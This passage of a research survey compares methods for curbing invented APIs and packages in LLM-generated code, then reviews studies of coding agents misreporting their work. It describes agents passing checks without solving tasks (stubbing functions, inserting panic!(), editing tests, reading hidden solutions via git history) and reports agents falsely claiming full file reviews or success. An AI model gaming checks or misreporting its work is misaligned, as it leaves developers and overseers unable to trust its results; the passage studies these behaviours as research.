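Mündler and colleagues also tested whether type constraints help models repair code. They collected every TypeScript program that had failed to compile in their unconstrained experiment, 292 for HumanEval and 248 for MBPP. They gave each of the six models the task, the faulty program and the compiler's error message, and allowed one attempt at a fix. For the constrained result, they kept the unconstrained fixes that compiled and regenerated the rest under constraints, as in their main experiment.

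Results for the 292 HumanEval programs:

| Model | Still fails to compile, ordinary repair | Still fails to compile, type-constrained | Passes tests, ordinary repair | Passes tests, type-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 194 | 103 | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 113 | 52 | 24.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 45 | 22 | 38.4% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 36 | 15 | 47.6% | 50.7% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 153 | 48 | 17.5% | 27.4% |
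| Qwen2.5 32B | 36 | 13 | 65.4% | 71.2% |

Gemma 2 2B made 98 of the 292 programs compile (34%) with ordinary repair and 189 (65%) with constraints. These percentages are calculated from the paper's table of counts, although its text gives 56.4% for the constrained repairs. Of the 91 additional programs that compiled, only about 27 passed their tests. Some of the gain may also come from the second attempt, which only the constrained method had.

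An error message evidently isn't enough for a weak model, which may not understand it or may introduce a new error while fixing the old one. The table also shows that a successful compilation can be weak evidence that code is correct. DeepSeek Coder and Qwen2.5 each left 36 programs that didn't compile, but Qwen2.5's repairs passed their tests far more often.

### Recent models with several rounds

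Models from 2026 make much better use of compiler messages. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues asked seven of them to translate C libraries into Rust and to write small command-line Rust programs that need a recently changed library function. Because the change is recent, the models' training data may describe a version that no longer works. The models had up to 20 rounds of feedback for the translations and 15 for the programs.

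Averaged over both tasks, 65.9% of programs had compiler errors without feedback and 20.7% with ordinary repair loops. The researchers' own method, which gives compiler feedback on unfinished code, lowered this to 13.1%. The table gives four models' results for the changed library functions:

| Model | No feedback: compiler errors | No feedback: passes tests | Feedback afterwards: compiler errors | Feedback afterwards: passes tests | Feedback during writing: compiler errors | Feedback during writing: passes tests |
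|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.7% | 43.3% | 6.7% | 85.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 65.0% | 35.0% | 13.3% | 75.0% | 3.3% | 80.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% | 53.3% | 16.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 90.0% | 10.0% | 43.3% | 48.3% | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The ordinary loop roughly doubled the number of correct programs even for the two strongest models here. The compiler checks calls against the installed version of the library, so it can catch errors caused by a model's outdated knowledge, and the model can try again until the call matches the library.

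Early feedback helps mainly by keeping error messages short, because one mistake near the top of a file can trigger many errors further down. Messages about finished files listed 13.8 errors on average, compared with 5.5 when the compiler checked unfinished code. In the median case, early checking reported an error 3 lines after the location the compiler would eventually give for it, compared with 89 lines for ordinary feedback.

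Checking code as the model writes it helps least with invented names. The early check can't reject a call to an undefined function until the model has finished, because the definition may still appear later in the file. Among the quarter of errors with the longest delays, about 90% involved names, imports, methods or functions that the compiler couldn't find.

There is less agreement on how many rounds are worthwhile. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) describes a system that allows only one repair, because the first fixes most errors and later ones rarely succeed. The useful number probably depends on how much new information each round brings. A second error message about the same missing name gives the model no new information, but in the Rust tasks each fix could reveal another error.

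### Adding the right definition to the error message

An error message usually identifies a wrong name without giving the right one. In *Iterative Refinement of Project-Level Code Context for Precise Code Generation*, Bi, Wan and colleagues (2024) combined the repair loop with retrieval to supply the right name. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 Turbo calls `reduce_noise` while writing a function to improve an image. The project has no such function, but it has `denoising.denoise`.

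The CoCoGen system first builds a database of every class, function and variable in the project. When static analysis finds an error in the generated code, such as a name missing from a module, a language model turns the error message into a database query. The query returns the definitions in that module, and a second search looks for code with a similar meaning. The system adds the results to the next prompt and repeats the process until no errors remain.

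This targets a common problem in project code. In an initial experiment, undefined names and misused APIs made up 64% of the errors in tasks that depended on a project, compared with 21% in self-contained tasks. In a tiny sample of 23 tasks that needed definitions from elsewhere in the project, GPT-3.5 Turbo found a correct solution within ten attempts for 3 (13.0%) without help, 5 (21.7%) with RepoCoder's repeated search and 9 (39.1%) with CoCoGen. For tasks that needed only definitions from the same class, RepoCoder did better than CoCoGen on the first attempt (35.5% against 28.0%).

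Studies of other languages suggest that compiler messages work best when they identify the fault precisely. *COBOLAssist* (2026) reports that compiler feedback reduced undefined objects from 11.4% to 3.1% and wrong data types from 12.2% to 3.8% in programs written in COBOL, an old business language, but misused built-in functions remained among the three most common errors. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that GPT-5 improved more from structured compiler messages than from plain-English instructions when writing Idris, a language with unusually strict types.

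Checker messages are less certain for Python, and a false alarm can make a model change a correct call. *ProjAgent* (2026) therefore reports an issue only if static analysis can confirm it. It runs for up to ten rounds, but any fabrication that static analysis can't confirm stays in the code.

### Correcting names without a model

For simple mistakes, a program can make the correction itself. Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis*, built such a tool for five Python libraries. It works on the program's syntax tree:

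1. It parses the code and collects the imports, the function calls and their arguments.
2. It loads each imported library and lists the functions that the installed version offers.
3. It looks up every call in that list. It also flags calls that lack their library's name, such as a bare `read_csv`, and some contradictions, such as passing a `.csv` file to `read_excel`.
4. It replaces an unknown function with the listed name that needs the fewest changes of letters, or adds a missing import, and turns the tree back into code.

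The tool would turn `pd.read_exel` into `pd.read_excel`, for example. It never runs the generated code, and the same input always gives the same correction. Checking all 200 test snippets took less than 0.2 seconds.

Of those snippets, 161 contained an error and 39 were clean. The tool detected 141 of the errors (87.6%), corrected 124 (77.0%) and flagged none of the clean snippets. It fixed 98% of the missing imports but only 70% of the misspelt functions.

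These rates probably overstate how well the method would work on ordinary generated code. The researchers selected the faulty snippets as examples of the errors the tool targets, and 110 of the 161 were misspelt calls. The names that models invent are often not misspellings of real ones, as Spracklen and colleagues found for package names. The test also included only 39 clean snippets, so the true false-alarm rate could be several percent even though the tool flagged none of them.

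Because the tool matches names by spelling, it can also choose one that exists but is wrong for the task. In one failure, it changed `np.arrya` to `np.array`, although the task called for `np.mean`. It would also fail on `sales.first_rows(5)`, because the correct method, `head`, is spelled nothing like `first_rows`.

### Language servers as tools for agents

Coding agents can look up names while they work. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a tool that lets an agent ask a language server where a function is defined, which code calls it and what parameters it takes. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from Python projects, MiniMax-M2.1 solved 70.4% with the tool and 68.4% without it, a gain of about ten problems. GLM-4.7 solved 67.6% with the tool and 66.2% without it, a gain of about seven. Both models also needed slightly fewer steps with the tool.

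When the researchers then trained their own agent to use the tool, it solved about as many problems as before (61.0% against 61.4%) but took 17.5% fewer steps. Part of that reduction may come from the extra training rather than the tool.

Xu (2026) found in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* that the benefit of a language server depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.8 had to list every place where a Python library calls a given function. With text search, 76% of the places it listed were real calls, and with a language server all of them were. Either way, it found only about two thirds of the calls.

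Text search succeeded every time at renaming a function across several files, while the language server succeeded in 67% of runs, or 83% when it also showed the lines around each use. One of the failures came from a comment that mentioned the old name, which a language server doesn't count as a use.

The scoring favoured a different tool in each test. Pyright supplied both the correct answers for the listing task and the language server's results, so the language server was almost guaranteed perfect precision. The renaming test was scored by searching the files for leftovers of the old name, which favours text search. Both tests were very small, with five functions in one and six in the other.

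More generally, a language server in Xu's study could return an incomplete answer without warning. Just after starting, Pyright reported one use of a function that it later found in 14 places, because it had not yet opened the other files. Another server found only 5 of 15 uses. An agent that trusts the first answer could wrongly conclude that a function is safe to change.

Agents also don't always use a language server when they have one. When Opus 4.8 could choose freely, it used the server for nearly half of its searches when listing calls, but never to find the file that needed fixing. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes a system that automatically shows the agent the language server's error messages after each relevant edit, with duplicates removed and a limit on their number.

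These experiments show how language servers affect an agent's success and effort, but none counted fabricated APIs, so they don't show how many the servers prevent.

### Training on the checker's verdict

The same messages could serve as a training signal. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes rewarding an agent after every action instead of only at the end of a task. In its simplest form, the reward for one action is

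*a* × (fall in *D*) + *b* × (rise in *S*) + *c* × (rise in *A*) − *d* × *E*

Here *D* is the number of error messages, *S* measures whether a planned edit has passed its safety checks, and *A* is the tool's confidence that it has found the symbol the agent meant. *E* is 1 if the tool itself reports a failure and 0 otherwise. The weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* set how much each part counts. In Zhang's example, an action removes three error messages, raises *S* by 1 and raises *A* by 0.24. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the reward is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024 = 1.924.

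The paper's main results are proofs about the reward, such as that it is never negative when every part improves or stays the same. These proofs don't establish how much an agent would learn from it. Zhang intends it as an addition to a reward for solving the task, which makes sense because an agent that deletes a line with an error lowers *D* by as much as one that corrects it. Biagiola and colleagues' reward for satisfying a type constrainer had a similar side effect on Gemma 2 2B.

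Adding a task reward should remove most of this incentive. Without the tool-failure term, the step rewards add up to the difference between the first and last states, whatever steps the agent took in between. A known result in reinforcement learning is that such rewards don't change which strategy is best for the task.

### Passing the check without solving the task

A repair loop has the same weakness, because it stops as soon as the checker has no more complaints. Suppose a function should return the first five rows of a table:

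```python
def preview(sales):
    return sales.first_rows(5)
```

If the checker can determine that `sales` is a pandas table, it reports that `first_rows` doesn't exist. Changing the call to `head` solves the problem. Replacing the line with `return None` also removes the error, but the function no longer does anything.

Stricter types make this harder. If the function declared that it returns a table, a type checker would reject `None`. But even Rust's compiler accepts `panic!()`, a command that stops the program when it runs, in place of a value of any type. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues rely on this to fill the gaps in unfinished code. A model could replace the whole body of a function it can't repair with `panic!()`, and the result would compile.

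Khati and colleagues describe Structural Trimming, a method that deliberately deletes the block of code around an invented name. This can prevent a security problem, but it leaves the function incomplete.

A model can also get an invented function name past the compiler by defining an empty function with that name. The compile check in *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* uses the same method to test C functions outside their projects. It adds a stand-in for every missing function, type or variable and recompiles until the code passes or fails for another reason, so a call to an invented function would pass. Matter's agents did something similar when they wrote their own replacement for a package they couldn't obtain.

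No published figure shows how often models repair code in these ways. The share of programs that compile but fail their tests gives only a loose upper limit, because it also includes programs with ordinary mistakes. When Claude Opus 4.8 translated C libraries with ordinary compiler feedback, 92.5% of its programs compiled and 61.0% passed their tests.

Tests can expose an empty function if they call it, but an agent may get around tests too. Some agents edit the tests. The agents in *SWE-Master* tried to read the official solution with `git log` and `git show`, which display a project's history, so the researchers had to block those commands.

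## Which approach removes the most errors, and at what cost?

Restricting decoding to a complete list of names removes the most fabricated APIs, because it removes all of them wherever it applies. Compiler feedback leaves some errors but has roughly doubled the share of working programs from strong 2026 models. These results come from different tasks and kinds of error. Only a few studies have tested several methods on the same models and tasks, and nearly all of those concern package names.

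### Four defences against invented packages

Once a model has written `pip install`, *PackMonitor* lets it name only packages on PyPI's list. The paper compares this method with retrieval, which adds real package names to the prompt; self-correction, in which the model checks and revises its own answer; and the two combined. With PackMonitor, the rate of made-up package names was zero for every model. The table gives the rates for the other methods.

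Invented packages, as a percentage of all packages named:

| Model | No defence | Retrieval | Self-correction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39 | 5.77 | 7.55 | 6.17 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27 | 5.94 | 3.98 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25 | 3.33 | 1.95 | 2.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93 | 4.79 | 3.93 | 4.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71 | 5.15 | 4.22 | 4.76 |

Self-correction helped every model a little. Retrieval made a clear difference only for DeepSeek-Coder, and adding it to self-correction made the results worse for three of the five models. Retrieval also raised the share of answers with at least one invented package for both Llama models, from 6.4% to 7.1% for one and from 8.2% to 9.0% for the other. The researchers suspect that the added text makes models overconfident. A simpler explanation is that both models named more packages with retrieval and so had more chances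 to get one wrong.

CodeLlama's 1.30% is the lowest rate in the table, but the model generated only 231 package names in that run, compared with 1,004 without a defence. The number of real packages among them fell from 941 to 228, so the low rate came with a large loss of useful answers.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples, had a stronger effect. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on answers without invented packages. On the tasks from their 2024 study, this cut DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented packages from 16.14% to 2.66% and CodeLlama's from 26.28% to 10.27%. It also made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval score fell from 72.6% to 45.7%, and CodeLlama's from 18.3% to 4.3%. PackMonitor's main test had to exclude the fine-tuned models because they often failed to follow the required answer format.

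### Eight small models in four languages

Djire and colleagues tested a wider range of defences on the same eight small models whose package counts they had corrected, in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. Some of the defences change how the decoder picks tokens without consulting a registry:

- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, whereas the study's ordinary decoding drew tokens at random according to their probabilities.
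- Nudging lets another model supply the next piece of text whenever the main model gives no token a probability above 0.4.
- Contrastive decoding compares the model's probabilities with those of a weaker predictor and favours tokens that the stronger one rates more highly.
- DoLa makes a similar comparison inside one model. A model computes its prediction in a series of layers, and DoLa favours tokens whose probability rises between an early layer and the last. The theory is that the later layers hold more factual knowledge.
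- ALCD applies DoLa's comparison only at some tokens.

The table averages the rates that Djire and colleagues list for each model and language. The last column leaves out the two DeepSeek-Coder models, whose results got much worse with several methods.

Average share of invented packages, in percent:

| Method | All models and languages | JavaScript only | Without DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
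| Ordinary decoding | 29.7 | 23.4 | 29.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 25.6 | 18.2 | 21.7 |
| Self-correction | 25.6 | 18.1 | 23.4 |
| Nudging | 26.5 | 18.5 | 17.1 |
| Contrastive decoding | 29.8 | 24.8 | 23.7 |
| DoLa | 38.0 | 35.0 | 23.1 |
| ALCD | 33.8 | 29.3 | 25.2 |
| Retrieval | 18.1 | 36.1 | 17.3 |

Retrieval had the lowest average error rate overall. It beat ordinary decoding in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and language, although the paper's abstract gives 18, and it was the best method in 19. It lowered the average rate by 10.7 percentage points in Python, 23.4 in Ruby and 24.9 in Rust. Within those three languages, the rate rose only for Mistral 7B in Rust, from 18.6% to 20.8%, an increase the paper's text does not account for.

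In JavaScript, retrieval raised the rate of invented packages for seven of the eight models, by 12.7 points on average. With retrieval, Gemma 1B invented 60.9% of its JavaScript packages but only 2.9% of its Rust packages, so the model's size can't explain the JavaScript result. Djire and colleagues suggest that the index of npm packages or the search settings may be the cause.

These gains are much larger than those in the PackMonitor study, perhaps partly because of the choice of tasks. A language model wrote each task in Djire and colleagues' study from the name and description of a popular package. The retrieval system then searched the registry those packages came from, so it had a good chance of finding the package each task was based on. It would not have this advantage with requests that developers write themselves.

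Nudging's average without DeepSeek-Coder is about as low as retrieval's, but there are two reasons for caution. According to the settings, the helper was the largest model in the same family, so the smallest models' results may reflect the larger model's answers. The models' output also included far fewer packages with nudging. In Python, it included about 60,000 real packages under ordinary decoding, 53,000 with retrieval and 14,000 with nudging.

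### Why contrastive methods did so poorly

The three contrastive methods all did worse on average than greedy decoding, which is simpler and faster. Most of the shortfall came from the DeepSeek-Coder models. Under DoLa, the smaller one invented 83.5% to 91.2% of its packages, depending on the language. For the other six models, contrastive methods improved on ordinary decoding but still did worse than greedy decoding.

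This conflicts with the first results for ALCD, reported in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which calls the method ActLCD. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small network to decide at each token whether to compare layers, using examples in which GPT-4o had marked the false passages. They tested nine models in two languages, and the models invented fewer packages with ActLCD than with greedy decoding in 17 of the 18 combinations. The average rate of invented packages fell from 15.9% to 12.6% in Python and from 12.3% to 8.4% in JavaScript.

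Djire and colleagues used a fixed rule instead of that trained network, comparing layers whenever the model spreads its probability widely over many tokens. Zhang and colleagues had also tried fixed rules, on general-knowledge questions that need several steps of reasoning. Their rules compared layers when the model was confident, and did worse than greedy decoding for four of five models. Neither experiment shows how the trained network would have done on Djire and colleagues' tasks.

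The two studies agree more closely on the models they both tested. For Mistral 7B in Python, Djire and colleagues' version lowered the rate from 14.6% under greedy decoding to 9.9%, and the trained version lowered it from 19.0% to 13.4%. Llama 3.1 8B also improved in both studies, so comparing layers probably helps some models. But it can only bring out what a model has already learned, and a user can't tell in advance whether a given model will behave like Mistral or like DeepSeek-Coder.

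Djire and colleagues also ran DoLa and ALCD with a penalty on repeated tokens, which they list for no other method. Answers in this test were comma-separated lists of names, so the penalty may have disrupted their format. For each method, they used the same settings on all models, and better settings might have narrowed the gap.

### Whether the remaining packages are useful

Djire and colleagues also measured whether the recommended packages suited the task. For each task, they built a reference set from the package behind the task and the real packages with the most similar descriptions. If *G* is the set of packages the model named and *R* is the reference set, the score combines two shares:

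precision = |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G*|, recall = |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that names nothing gets a usefulness score of zero. Greedy decoding had the highest average score under all five versions of the reference set, followed by self-correction and nudging. Retrieval removed the most invented names, but the comparison apparently doesn't include a usefulness score for it.

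The scores are low for every method, partly because of how the measure works. The average score was 15.5 out of 100 with one package in the reference set, but 4.3 with ten, because a model that names two or three packages can't cover ten. Similar descriptions are also only a rough sign that two packages do the same job. The ranking of methods is therefore more informative than the scores.

The researchers then had the models write complete programs, but did not test retrieval on this task. Self-correction increased the number of both real and invented packages in the code, so its advantage in recommending packages did not extend to writing programs. Some of the other methods damaged the code. With nudging, 29% of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's Rust programs had syntax errors, while ordinary and greedy decoding produced almost none for six of the eight models.

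### Prompts that contain a false name

A user may ask for a package that doesn't exist, perhaps because another model recommended it. Djire and colleagues collected 1,000 names that models had invented for Python and 1,000 for JavaScript, and confirmed that neither registry listed them. They then told the models to install and use these packages, and reused the names for Ruby and Rust.

The average rate of invented packages rose from 29.7% to 73.2% under ordinary decoding. The largest increase was 74 points, for Gemma 4B in JavaScript. Greedy decoding was no better, at 74.7%. Retrieval lowered the average to 59.3% and self-correction lowered it to 59.9%. One or the other gave the best result in 29 of 32 combinations. Self-correction worked best for the more capable models. Llama 3.1 8B's rate in Python fell from 71.4% to 32.5%, while the smallest DeepSeek-Coder's did not fall.

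Methods that only adjust probabilities are unlikely to help when the prompt already contains a false package name, because the model tends to copy it. PackMonitor would block that name in an installation command no matter who suggested it, but would still force the model to name another package.

### Combining retrieval with constraints

Retrieval changes the prompt and constrained decoding changes the choice of tokens, so a system can use both. Agrawal and colleagues tested this combination on SantaCoder, using their monitor with an existing technique that selects helpful project code for the prompt. The model again had six attempts at each unfinished method.

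| SantaCoder setting | At least one attempt compiles | Best match with the original code |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.97% | 32.10% |
| Project code in the prompt | 66.39% | 36.21% |
| Monitor | 73.03% | 34.25% |
| Both | 78.14% | 37.97% |

Project code alone raised the compilation rate by 6.4 points and the monitor alone by 13.1. Together they raised it by 18.2, slightly less than the sum of the separate gains. The monitor improved compilation more, while the project code brought the result closer to what the developer had written.

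When the prompt included the code after the gap as well as the code before it, the compilation rate rose to 68.2% without the monitor and 80.2% with it. Adding the definitions of relevant types raised the rate with the monitor only to 80.3%, presumably because the monitor had already prevented most of the errors that those definitions would have helped with.

### The approaches side by side

This table collects the main results from the whole field. "Token probabilities" means the method needs the model's next-token probabilities and control over which token the decoder picks.

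| Approach | Source of facts | Guarantee | Models tested | Errors, before → after | Effect on correctness | Extra time or work | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type constraints | TypeScript's typing rules | finished programs compile | six open models, 2 to 34 billion parameters | programs with compiler errors: 75% fewer on HumanEval | 3.5% relative gain if applied only to failed programs; loss of 1 to 10 points if applied to all | at least one check per token | token probabilities |
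| Monitor (Agrawal and colleagues) | language server | names after a dot are on the server's list | five models, up to 175 billion parameters | SantaCoder's methods with no compiling attempt: 40% → 27% | no unit tests | 83% slower | token probabilities |
| Web API constraints | OpenAPI specification | endpoints and parameters exist | 23 open models | responses with invented names: 31% → 0% | correct answers: 13% → 28% | pattern checks during each request | token probabilities |
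| *PackMonitor* | PyPI's list | packages in recognised commands exist | five open models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | invented packages: 3–26% → 0% | HumanEval unchanged | 7–28% slower | token probabilities |
| Docstring grammar | library docstrings | none for calls through variables | three open models, 2 to 8 billion parameters | invented features: fewer in 6 of 9 tests | lower in 6 of 9 tests | a grammar check per token | token probabilities |
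| ActLCD (Zhang and colleagues) | none outside the model | none | nine open models | invented Python packages: 15.9% → 12.6% | no test on code | 7–62% slower | the model's layers |
| Package retrieval (Djire and colleagues) | package registries | none | eight open models, 1 to 8 billion parameters | invented packages: 29.7% → 18.1% | no usefulness score | a search and a longer prompt | any model |
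| Documentation retrieval | library documentation | none | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, among others | GPT-4o's invalid calls to rare functions: 61% → 45% | GPT-4.1 on version-specific tasks: 48.5% → 58.5% | a search and a longer prompt | any model |
| Fine-tuning | package lists, used to filter training data | none | two open models, about 7 billion parameters | DeepSeek-Coder's invented packages: 16.1% → 2.7% | HumanEval: 72.6% → 45.7% | training for each model | the model's weights |
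| Compiler feedback on finished code (Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues) | Rust compiler and installed libraries | accepted programs compile | seven models in use in 2026 | programs with compiler errors: 65.9% → 20.7% | Claude Opus 4.8 on changed functions: 43% → 85% | up to 20 rounds | any model |
| Compiler feedback during writing (Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues) | Rust compiler and installed libraries | accepted programs compile | the same seven models | programs with compiler errors: 65.9% → 13.1% | Claude Opus 4.8 on changed functions: 43% → 87% | interruptions and rewriting | any model |
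| Automatic name correction | installed library | none | 200 prepared snippets | 77% of errors corrected | may choose the wrong function | under 0.2 seconds for all snippets | any model |

The rows can't be ranked by error reduction. Some count invented packages, while others count every program that fails to compile, including those with ordinary type errors. The models range from 350-million-parameter models to Claude Opus 4.8, and weaker models make more errors that can be removed. PackMonitor removed every invented package, but these made up only 3% to 26% of the packages named, depending on the model and the tasks. Compiler feedback on finished code repaired about 45% of all programs, though a fifth were still broken afterward.

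The same method can give very different results on the same model. With retrieval, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's rate of invented packages fell from 8.4% to 5.8% in the PackMonitor experiment, from 16.1% to 12.2% in Spracklen and colleagues' study, and from 12.6% to 9.4% on Djire and colleagues' Python tasks, but it rose from 10.2% to 36.0% on their JavaScript tasks. Results also depend on how a method is applied, as Biagiola and colleagues showed for the type constraints in the first row.

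The table supports choosing an approach based on the facts available. A complete, machine-readable list, such as a package registry or a good API specification, is worth enforcing during decoding if the developer controls the decoder. If the list has gaps, retrieval and a compiler are safer because they still let the model write a correct name that the list omits.

### Running time

PackMonitor's designers timed all the methods that need no training. Compared with ordinary decoding, the average answer took:

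- 7% to 28% longer with PackMonitor
- 10% to 70% longer with retrieval
- 5% to 94% longer with self-correction
- 32% to 165% longer with retrieval and self-correction together

These times are for whole answers, so they also depend on the answers' length. CodeLlama named 50% more packages under PackMonitor, which may explain some of its 24% delay.

To time their monitor, Agrawal and colleagues ran 500 completions with and without it. They controlled for length by keeping only the 161 in which the model wrote the same number of tokens both times. The monitor made these 83% slower on average.

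ActLCD took between 7% (DeepSeek-V2-Lite) and 62% (GLM-4 9B) longer per token than greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that it took 3% to 5% longer than DoLa, but DoLa is itself slow.

Checking code while the model writes it can also save time, because it may replace several rounds of repair. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) describes Hydra, a system for C and C++ that sends partial code to a modified compiler. When the compiler finds an error, Hydra goes back to an earlier point in the code and continues from there. Hydra and ordinary repair both removed nearly all the errors that a compiler can detect, but Hydra took less time and used fewer tokens.

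Building the checker also takes work. Constrained decoders often have to reimplement a language's rules, which is why existing ones cover only syntax or part of the type system, as Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues point out. Checking against a package list doesn't require this, and a repair loop can use the compiler as it is.

### Access to commercial models

Retrieval, self-correction and compiler feedback only exchange text with the model, so they work with any commercial service. Fine-tuning needs the model's weights or a provider that offers training. DoLa and ActLCD read the model's inner layers, which in practice limits them to open models.

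Constrained decoding falls in between, because a service can support it without releasing the model. In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues ran their monitor with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 through Microsoft's Azure service. Their software includes an approximate version of the monitor for services that let users block only a limited number of tokens. Maninger and colleagues, however, could not apply their web API constraints to GPT-4o.

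None of the studies compared here lists which commercial services in late 2026 accept a custom grammar or return token probabilities, and a provider can change what it supports with any release. The kind of access determines which rules a developer can enforce. A service that accepts a context-free grammar could in principle enforce an approved list of packages or the endpoints of one web service, but not a type system.

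## How often do coding agents misreport what they did?

A coding agent also reports on its work, and a developer who didn't follow the session may have to rely mostly on that report. These reports contain many environment claims, which are statements about a file, command, test, tool result or completed task that can be checked against a record. For example, "I ran the tests and they passed" can be checked against the session's transcript, which contains each command the agent ran and its output. In a 2026 sample of real sessions, 37% of reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Rates in other studies range from 6% to 76%, mostly because the studies count different things.

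### False claims, omissions and mistakes

An agent's claim is false if it contradicts the record of what the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to check 240 files of mathematical proofs. It opened one file and reported that it had read all 240 "in full".

An omission leaves out something the reader needs to know. In another task, GPT-5.6 Terra had to decide whether a payments program was ready for release. It truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". But compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents, and it didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of the files.

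An honest mistake about the code is a wrong belief about what the program does. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist", but the routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

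Some of the claims agents make can't be checked from the transcript. In another session, an agent blamed an app's missing sound on one function, `createMediaStreamDestination()`, but never tested that function in isolation. The later workaround also bypassed several other components, so it couldn't confirm that the function was the cause.

Researchers define misreporting differently. Smyth and colleagues use "overclaim" only for false claims, and "misleading" for both false claims and omissions. Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the record contradicts it or it goes beyond the evidence. Their definition includes the claims about the database and the sound, but not a pure omission.

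None of these categories requires an intention to deceive. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes running 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours. The models produced plainly self-serving falsehoods, but none wrote in its reasoning that it intended to lie.

### Claims to have read every file

Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five review tasks with 100 to 519 files each, and ran each task 20 times per model. The prompts asked the agents to describe what their review had covered. A program then searched the transcript and counted a file as opened if a tool's output included even one line found only in that file, which is a lenient test. For incomplete reviews, a language model compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files.

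Outcomes as a percentage of each model's runs:

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Omitted the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
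| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks only) | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| Four open models | 39 | 15 | 8 | 38 |
| All models | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |

About two thirds of the reviews were incomplete, and 80% of the incomplete ones were misleading. The ranking of models depends on whether omissions count as misreporting. Grok 4.6 made far fewer false claims than Claude Sonnet 5, but with omissions included, each model misled the user in 62% of runs.

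The researchers had planted defects in the files, such as a program that stored full payment-card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

These rates come from demanding tasks. The researchers used large collections of files and spread the evidence for some defects across several files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce overclaiming.

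### Reports from real sessions

Yang and colleagues sampled sessions from public software projects whose developers had chosen to publish their logs. They compared the claims in one report per session with the earlier conversation and tool output. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. Judging from the published accuracy figures for the study's automatic detector, about a fifth of the 2,356 claims used to test it were unfaithful.

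The researchers also analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. Another 13% misdescribed something the agent had observed. In one case, an agent told the user "All clean" after reading only one line of a code checker's output, which gave the number of files checked and showed that no fixes had been made. The checker can print that line even when it finds errors. In another case, the agent announced that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check applied to an older version. Dealing with a disputed claim took 4.3 further user turns on average.

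In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 cases in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent's behaviour. In 22.6% of these cases, the agent had misreported its own work. That is about 3,640 cases, so at most 18% of sessions contained one. This is well below the 37% that Yang and colleagues found by checking the reports directly, probably because developers can object only to errors they notice.

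Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate reports made up a growing share of complaints, while complaints overall became less frequent. The growth was not statistically significant within either editor-based or command-line sessions, so some of it may reflect a shift to command-line agents, where inaccurate reports make up 26.7% of complaints, compared with 20.4% in editors.

### Why the rates differ so much

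Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system contradicts it. In simulated customer service, this happened in 616 of the 1,730 runs that failed (36%), or 6% of all 9,876 runs. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, agents falsely claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs in which they explicitly recorded success or failure. The AppWorld agents used older models such as GPT-4o.

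*AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building and editing other agents. In the editing tasks, 13 of the 33 delivered agents made a claim about their own actions that the records contradicted. A delivered agent counted if this happened in any of its test cases, so the rate is higher than it would be if each claim were counted separately.

| Study | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
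| Smyth and colleagues | false claim of a full review | all runs | 36% |
| Smyth and colleagues | false claim of a full review | incomplete reviews | 53% |
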